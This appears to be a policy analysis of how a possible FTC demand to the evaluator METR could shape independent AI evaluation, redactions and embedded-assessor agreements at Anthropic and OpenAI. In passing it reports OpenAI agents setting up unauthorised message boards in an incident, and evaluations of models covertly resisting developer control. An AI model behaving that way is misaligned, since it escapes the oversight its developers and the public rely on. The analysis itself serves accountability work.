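The most informative document would be a CID addressed to METR, if one exists. It would contain the FTC's questions and state the period METR had to cover. A period beginning in May or June 2026 would suggest that the FTC was interested in that summer's incidents, while one beginning in December 2023, when METR became a separate organisation, would suggest an interest in METR itself. The commissioners' resolution attached to the CID would probably help less, because the FTC can use a broad resolution for many different investigations. METR could normally publish a CID if it chose to.

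The demands already sent to OpenAI and Anthropic could be nearly as useful, but nobody has published them. If METR appears in them beside questions about security incidents, the FTC is probably treating it as a witness. If it appears beside questions about advertising, the FTC may be more interested in how the companies have used METR's reviews. Questions about a slowdown or lobbying would support the competition theory.

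Some of this could become public without anyone's cooperation. Anthropic has prepared a prospectus for its stock market debut, and companies that sell shares to the public must disclose significant legal risks, so its filings may describe the investigation in more detail than the FTC has. But none of these documents would necessarily reveal a hidden motive. In the Media Matters case, the judges relied on earlier public statements by Ferguson and his staff. For METR, the equivalent evidence would be internal FTC correspondence from before 30 September that shows who first suggested including METR and why, and METR would probably have to sue to get it.

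## What an FTC demand could change for independent evaluators

An FTC demand to METR, whatever its purpose, would affect what AI companies are willing to show outsiders. Companies could become more guarded, because anything they told an evaluator might reach a regulator. Evaluations could also become more useful, because companies could no longer keep a finding from the authorities by redacting it.

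### How a demand could reduce access

METR gets most of its non-public information under contracts that limit what it may pass on, but those contracts don't bind the FTC. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, and courts generally don't accept a private promise of secrecy as a reason to ignore a valid demand. A company that shares a secret with METR therefore takes some risk that the FTC will read it.

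Sharing information with an evaluator adds little risk for a company if the FTC could get the same information elsewhere. For example, the FTC can demand OpenAI's transcripts from OpenAI, so giving METR a copy exposes little more. But some material exists only because an evaluator visited, such as notes of conversations with staff, early drafts and blunt private assessments of a company's safeguards. A company's lawyers would probably worry more about letting METR interview the people who built a model than about letting it test the model.

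Something similar has already happened in cybersecurity. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the security firm Mandiant's report on a theft of customer data, rejecting the bank's argument that the report was protected legal work. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report, so that opponents would have less to obtain. This made it harder for companies to learn from their own breaches.

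AI companies could do the same by hiring evaluators through outside law firms, asking for feedback by phone, or forbidding visitors to take notes home. These steps wouldn't protect them completely, because the FTC can also demand testimony, but a researcher's memory of a meeting a year ago is much weaker evidence than a dated note.

A demand would also take up the evaluator's time, even if companies changed nothing. Somebody has to find and read every document that a request covers. At a page a minute, one person would need about 17 working weeks to read the roughly 41,000 pages that NewsGuard produced. METR restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers on each evaluation, so it couldn't easily give the job to temporary staff, and the reading would take those researchers away from testing new models.

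METR could afford legal fees more easily than most evaluators because of the donations it recently received. A small group might have to cut back its research while it fought the FTC, as Media Matters did.

The effect on METR's writing is harder to predict. METR rates incidents for "deceptiveness", which is close to the wording of the FTC Act. An evaluator that expected to testify might choose a blander word or leave the judgement out. Some of this caution would be useful, since people who expect to be questioned under oath check their facts. But METR has admitted that its relations with companies influenced the August report, and it would now also have to think about a regulator when it writes.

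### How a demand could make evaluations more useful

A company's right to redact material from METR's public reports doesn't keep that material from the FTC, which could use a CID to request unredacted drafts and whatever the company gave METR. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists a version with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If METR kept those answers, they could be especially valuable because they are a company's statements about its own safety to someone other than a customer or a regulator. The FTC could compare them with what the company told the public.

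A dispute in Britain shows the limits of voluntary requests. On 27 November the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic about METR's study of how far AI was speeding up the company's research, and requested the full text. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not provide the redacted material because it might help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

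The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee doing essential scrutiny. The FTC would be in a stronger position than Byrne, because it can ask a court to enforce a demand and the law already requires it to protect trade secrets.

A demand might also make evaluators less dependent on companies' goodwill. A company can now respond to an unwelcome report by not inviting the evaluator back, and nobody is likely to ask why. A company under investigation would have to consider how that would look. It would also have a reason to keep working with evaluators, since an outside report is useful evidence that it took reasonable care.

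A settlement could go further, though this is the least certain of the possible benefits. The FTC's data-security settlements have often required companies to undergo outside assessments every two years for as long as 20 years. Similar terms would require an AI company to admit an evaluator even if it disliked the last report. The company has usually chosen the assessor in those settlements, sometimes subject to FTC approval, so evaluators would still depend on the company to some extent. A demand alone gives METR no right to enter any company's offices.

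### The August report after a demand

METR's report on the Hugging Face incident is a good test of both arguments, because METR described much of what it had to leave out. METR has not publicly said what the investigators took away from OpenAI's offices, so the middle column here is partly guesswork:

| Item missing from the public report | Could METR hold it? | Does OpenAI hold it? |
|---|---|---|
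| About 70 or more verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning | Yes, if it kept the private report | Yes |
| How OpenAI trained and used the unreleased model | Some of it, in drafts | Yes |
| Some figures on the size of the transcripts, and part of one agent's name | Perhaps, in drafts | Yes |
| Two earlier versions of the report, and OpenAI's comments | Probably | Yes |
| Notes of conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Probably | Perhaps not |
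| About 1,300 full transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries | Probably not | Yes |
| Training data, the unreleased model, and records from outside the agreed dates | No | Yes, where they survive |

A demand to METR would therefore give the FTC much of the material that OpenAI redacted, but little that OpenAI never shared with METR. Only OpenAI could supply the evidence needed to find out why its agents behaved as they did.

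METR could add most on the researchers' conversations with the investigators. Several researchers said that the models had tended to set up improvised, unauthorised message boards since at least May. The report gives no names or dates for these remarks. Notes of these conversations might show who at OpenAI knew about this tendency before July, which would matter if the FTC were considering whether the company could have foreseen the attack.

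METR also accepted several claims on OpenAI's word, and marked them with phrases such as "OpenAI stated". Two of these were that the transcripts were unredacted and that OpenAI's own researchers could no longer use the unreleased model. METR's files can't confirm either claim, but they would show the FTC what OpenAI said and when, and the agency could then demand proof from OpenAI. The FTC could also question Ryan Greenblatt, but he works for Redwood Research, which is separate from METR and might need its own demand.

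FTC staff would see whatever METR handed over, and could share it with Congress or state agencies. Sharing with state agencies should concern OpenAI, because lawyers for the eight states that sued it in October would have good reason to ask the FTC for help.

Readers of METR's report would probably see nothing new. OpenAI's redaction right would still bind METR after a demand, so METR could not publish the missing excerpts itself. They would become public only if the FTC used them in a case and the judge did not seal them. A demand would mainly benefit the government, but the public would share any loss of access in future investigations.

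### The access agreements of autumn 2026

Since the investigation became public, both companies have given evaluators more access. On 15 October, the day after the FTC sent its first demands, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". This made METR an embedded assessor, an outside evaluator whose staff work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The team's six members use internal tools in Anthropic's offices and on its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings but cannot veto the publication of METR's conclusions.

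Five days later, METR published a critical review of one of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

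In the review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but the FTC could demand the examples. The review is also evidence that the investigation had not frightened METR into silence, though only weak evidence, because METR had probably done much of the work before 30 September.

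OpenAI's agreements followed on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. All four can publish something, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The details vary:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Terms on access and publication |
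|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly resist their developers' control | Six staff for four months. Two public reports. |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. A second assessment, of monitoring, is provisionally agreed. |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December. No published results on models used only inside OpenAI. |
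| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public. |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly as essential. According to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

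Apollo also accepted an unusual rule that it cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's claim without establishing it another way. The FTC could still ask Apollo what the engineer said.

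Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, and will report which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings, so the FTC could demand the full report from OpenAI's side rather than from Transluce.

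These terms disappointed several researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

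The gap between Altman's promise and the agreements is roughly what the first argument predicts, since the limits fall on staff conversations and internal messages. But OpenAI had enough reason to be cautious about what its staff told evaluators even without the FTC. In early October it fired three safety researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs. The researchers also accused the company of putting corporate interests above safety (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

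Companies had also placed some restrictions on outside evaluators before news of the investigation became public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined earlier that month to submit its latest model to the UK's AI Security Institute.

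The new access isn't good evidence that an FTC demand would be harmless, either. Both companies had promised it before 30 September, Amodei for Anthropic earlier that month and Altman for OpenAI on the 12th. The White House accord of 29 September also committed companies to working with outside evaluators. Breaking those promises within weeks would have been embarrassing, whatever the companies' lawyers thought about the FTC. No demand to METR has become public, so companies may not yet have had to deal with the consequences of one.

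The agreements are also short. Apollo's four-month agreement should end around March 2027, and Transluce's six-week agreement should end in January, with a broader assessment intended to follow. If lawyers want stricter rules on notes and interviews, they can ask for them when the companies negotiate the next agreements.

Such a change might be hard to see. METR's team at Anthropic and Transluce's at OpenAI already use company equipment, which probably leaves fewer records in the evaluators' hands. There are good security reasons for this arrangement. METR (2026) disclosed that the attackers who probed its systems in May had tried to reach internal data. Keeping fewer company secrets on an evaluator's own computers limits both what hackers could steal and what the evaluator could give the FTC, so outsiders will struggle to tell which reason motivated a company.

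### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory is an earlier example of a research group under official pressure. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, founded it in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms. During the 2020 election it worked with the University of Washington and others to track false claims about voting, and it reported some posts to the platforms. Republicans in Congress accused the researchers of helping the government censor conservatives. The House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023, and conservative groups and activists sued.

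In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford was winding the group down. Stamos had stopped leading it the previous November, and the university had not renewed the contract of the group's research manager, Renée DiResta. According to Platformer, Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal defence. Jordan welcomed the news of the wind-down as a victory for free speech.

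Stanford denied that it was dismantling the Observatory. It said that work on child safety and other subjects would continue under new leadership, and that the founding grants were about to run out. It also said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research. The funding and legal explanations are compatible, because a donor might well hesitate to renew a grant to a group that was in the news mainly for being sued. But nobody outside Stanford and its donors can say how much each contributed to the decline.

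Pressure of this kind does not always close a research group. Researchers at the University of Washington faced many of the same accusations and official requests, yet the university's Center for an Informed Public went on studying election rumours in 2024. Money and a supportive institution seem to matter a great deal.

By that standard METR looks fairly safe, since it has recent funding and might face only a limited set of questions as a witness, whereas the Observatory's critics were attacking its own conduct. However, the Stanford case offers little evidence about access, which is METR's main weakness. The Observatory could study much of its subject by reading public posts, but METR needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. It could therefore keep all its staff and donors and still lose the ability to do its most important work.

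### Possible protections

The easiest protection is a better contract, which AI companies and evaluators could adopt without waiting for Congress. An evaluator could promise to tell the company promptly about any demand, give it time to object, and hand over no more than the law required. The company would then know what to expect, and METR would not have to decide alone which secrets to defend.

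Clauses on compelled disclosure would not stop a determined FTC, though, and some versions could do harm. A company might insist that evaluators delete their notes soon after each visit, which would make it harder for METR to defend its findings if anyone disputed them. Destroying relevant records can also be obstruction of justice once an evaluator expects a demand, and METR has had reason to expect one since 30 September. A clause should therefore cover notice and objections, but not deletion.

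Congress could instead protect good-faith evaluation by law, but most proposals address threats other than CIDs. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models responsibly. *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, records an August 2026 panel whose subjects included liability safe harbours. Neither a company's promise nor immunity from lawsuits would excuse METR from answering a CID.

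A 2005 law on medical errors offers a closer model. American hospitals can report errors to patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot order anyone to disclose the resulting analysis. The law doesn't protect the patient's original records, so a hospital can't hide them by sending them to the organisation. A similar law for AI might protect an evaluator's notes and drafts while still letting the FTC obtain the company's transcripts and incident logs.

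Shielding evaluators' notes from regulators would answer most of the worry about access, but it could also hide the only proof that an evaluator had warned a company about a dangerous fault months before it hurt someone. A company could then invite METR in, listen to its warnings and do nothing, knowing that no regulator would read them. An exception for specific warnings of serious harm would help, although lawyers would argue about which warnings qualified.

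Official incident investigators would relieve METR of some of this work. They could compel evidence about a serious incident, including the training data that OpenAI kept out of the August investigation, without needing a company's permission or worrying about being invited back. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, similarly wanted the government to examine systemic failures to inform regulation. Congress could copy the rule that bars people from using National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which partly separates finding the cause of an accident from assigning blame.

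A board independent of the companies would still depend on the government. The United States set up a board of this kind, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022 to review serious hacking incidents. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. The government could likewise dismiss an AI board's members during an investigation that embarrassed a powerful company or official. Congress could make this less likely by creating the board in law and giving its members fixed terms, but the board would probably still need private evaluators as a check.

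The last proposal is to license evaluators. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit among a bank's employees. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A licence could fix this by giving its holder a legal right to enter and see certain records, so that a company would gain nothing by keeping a troublesome evaluator out. The holder would also have a duty to report serious dangers to the government.

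The rules would have to define who qualifies as an independent evaluator. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that accountants follow, partly because some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. METR disclosed those ties itself, and it shares a research centre with some AI laboratory staff. Strict rules could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work, at least until others had learned it, while loose rules would officially approve the present arrangement.

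An even bigger problem is that whoever grants a licence can also withdraw it. A court thought the FTC had probably retaliated against Media Matters. An agency that wanted to do the same to an evaluator could silence it by withdrawing its licence, without sending it any questions. Voluntary standards avoid that danger, but a company that dislikes one can refuse to work with anyone who follows it. Transluce plans to document its working conditions at OpenAI under one such standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.
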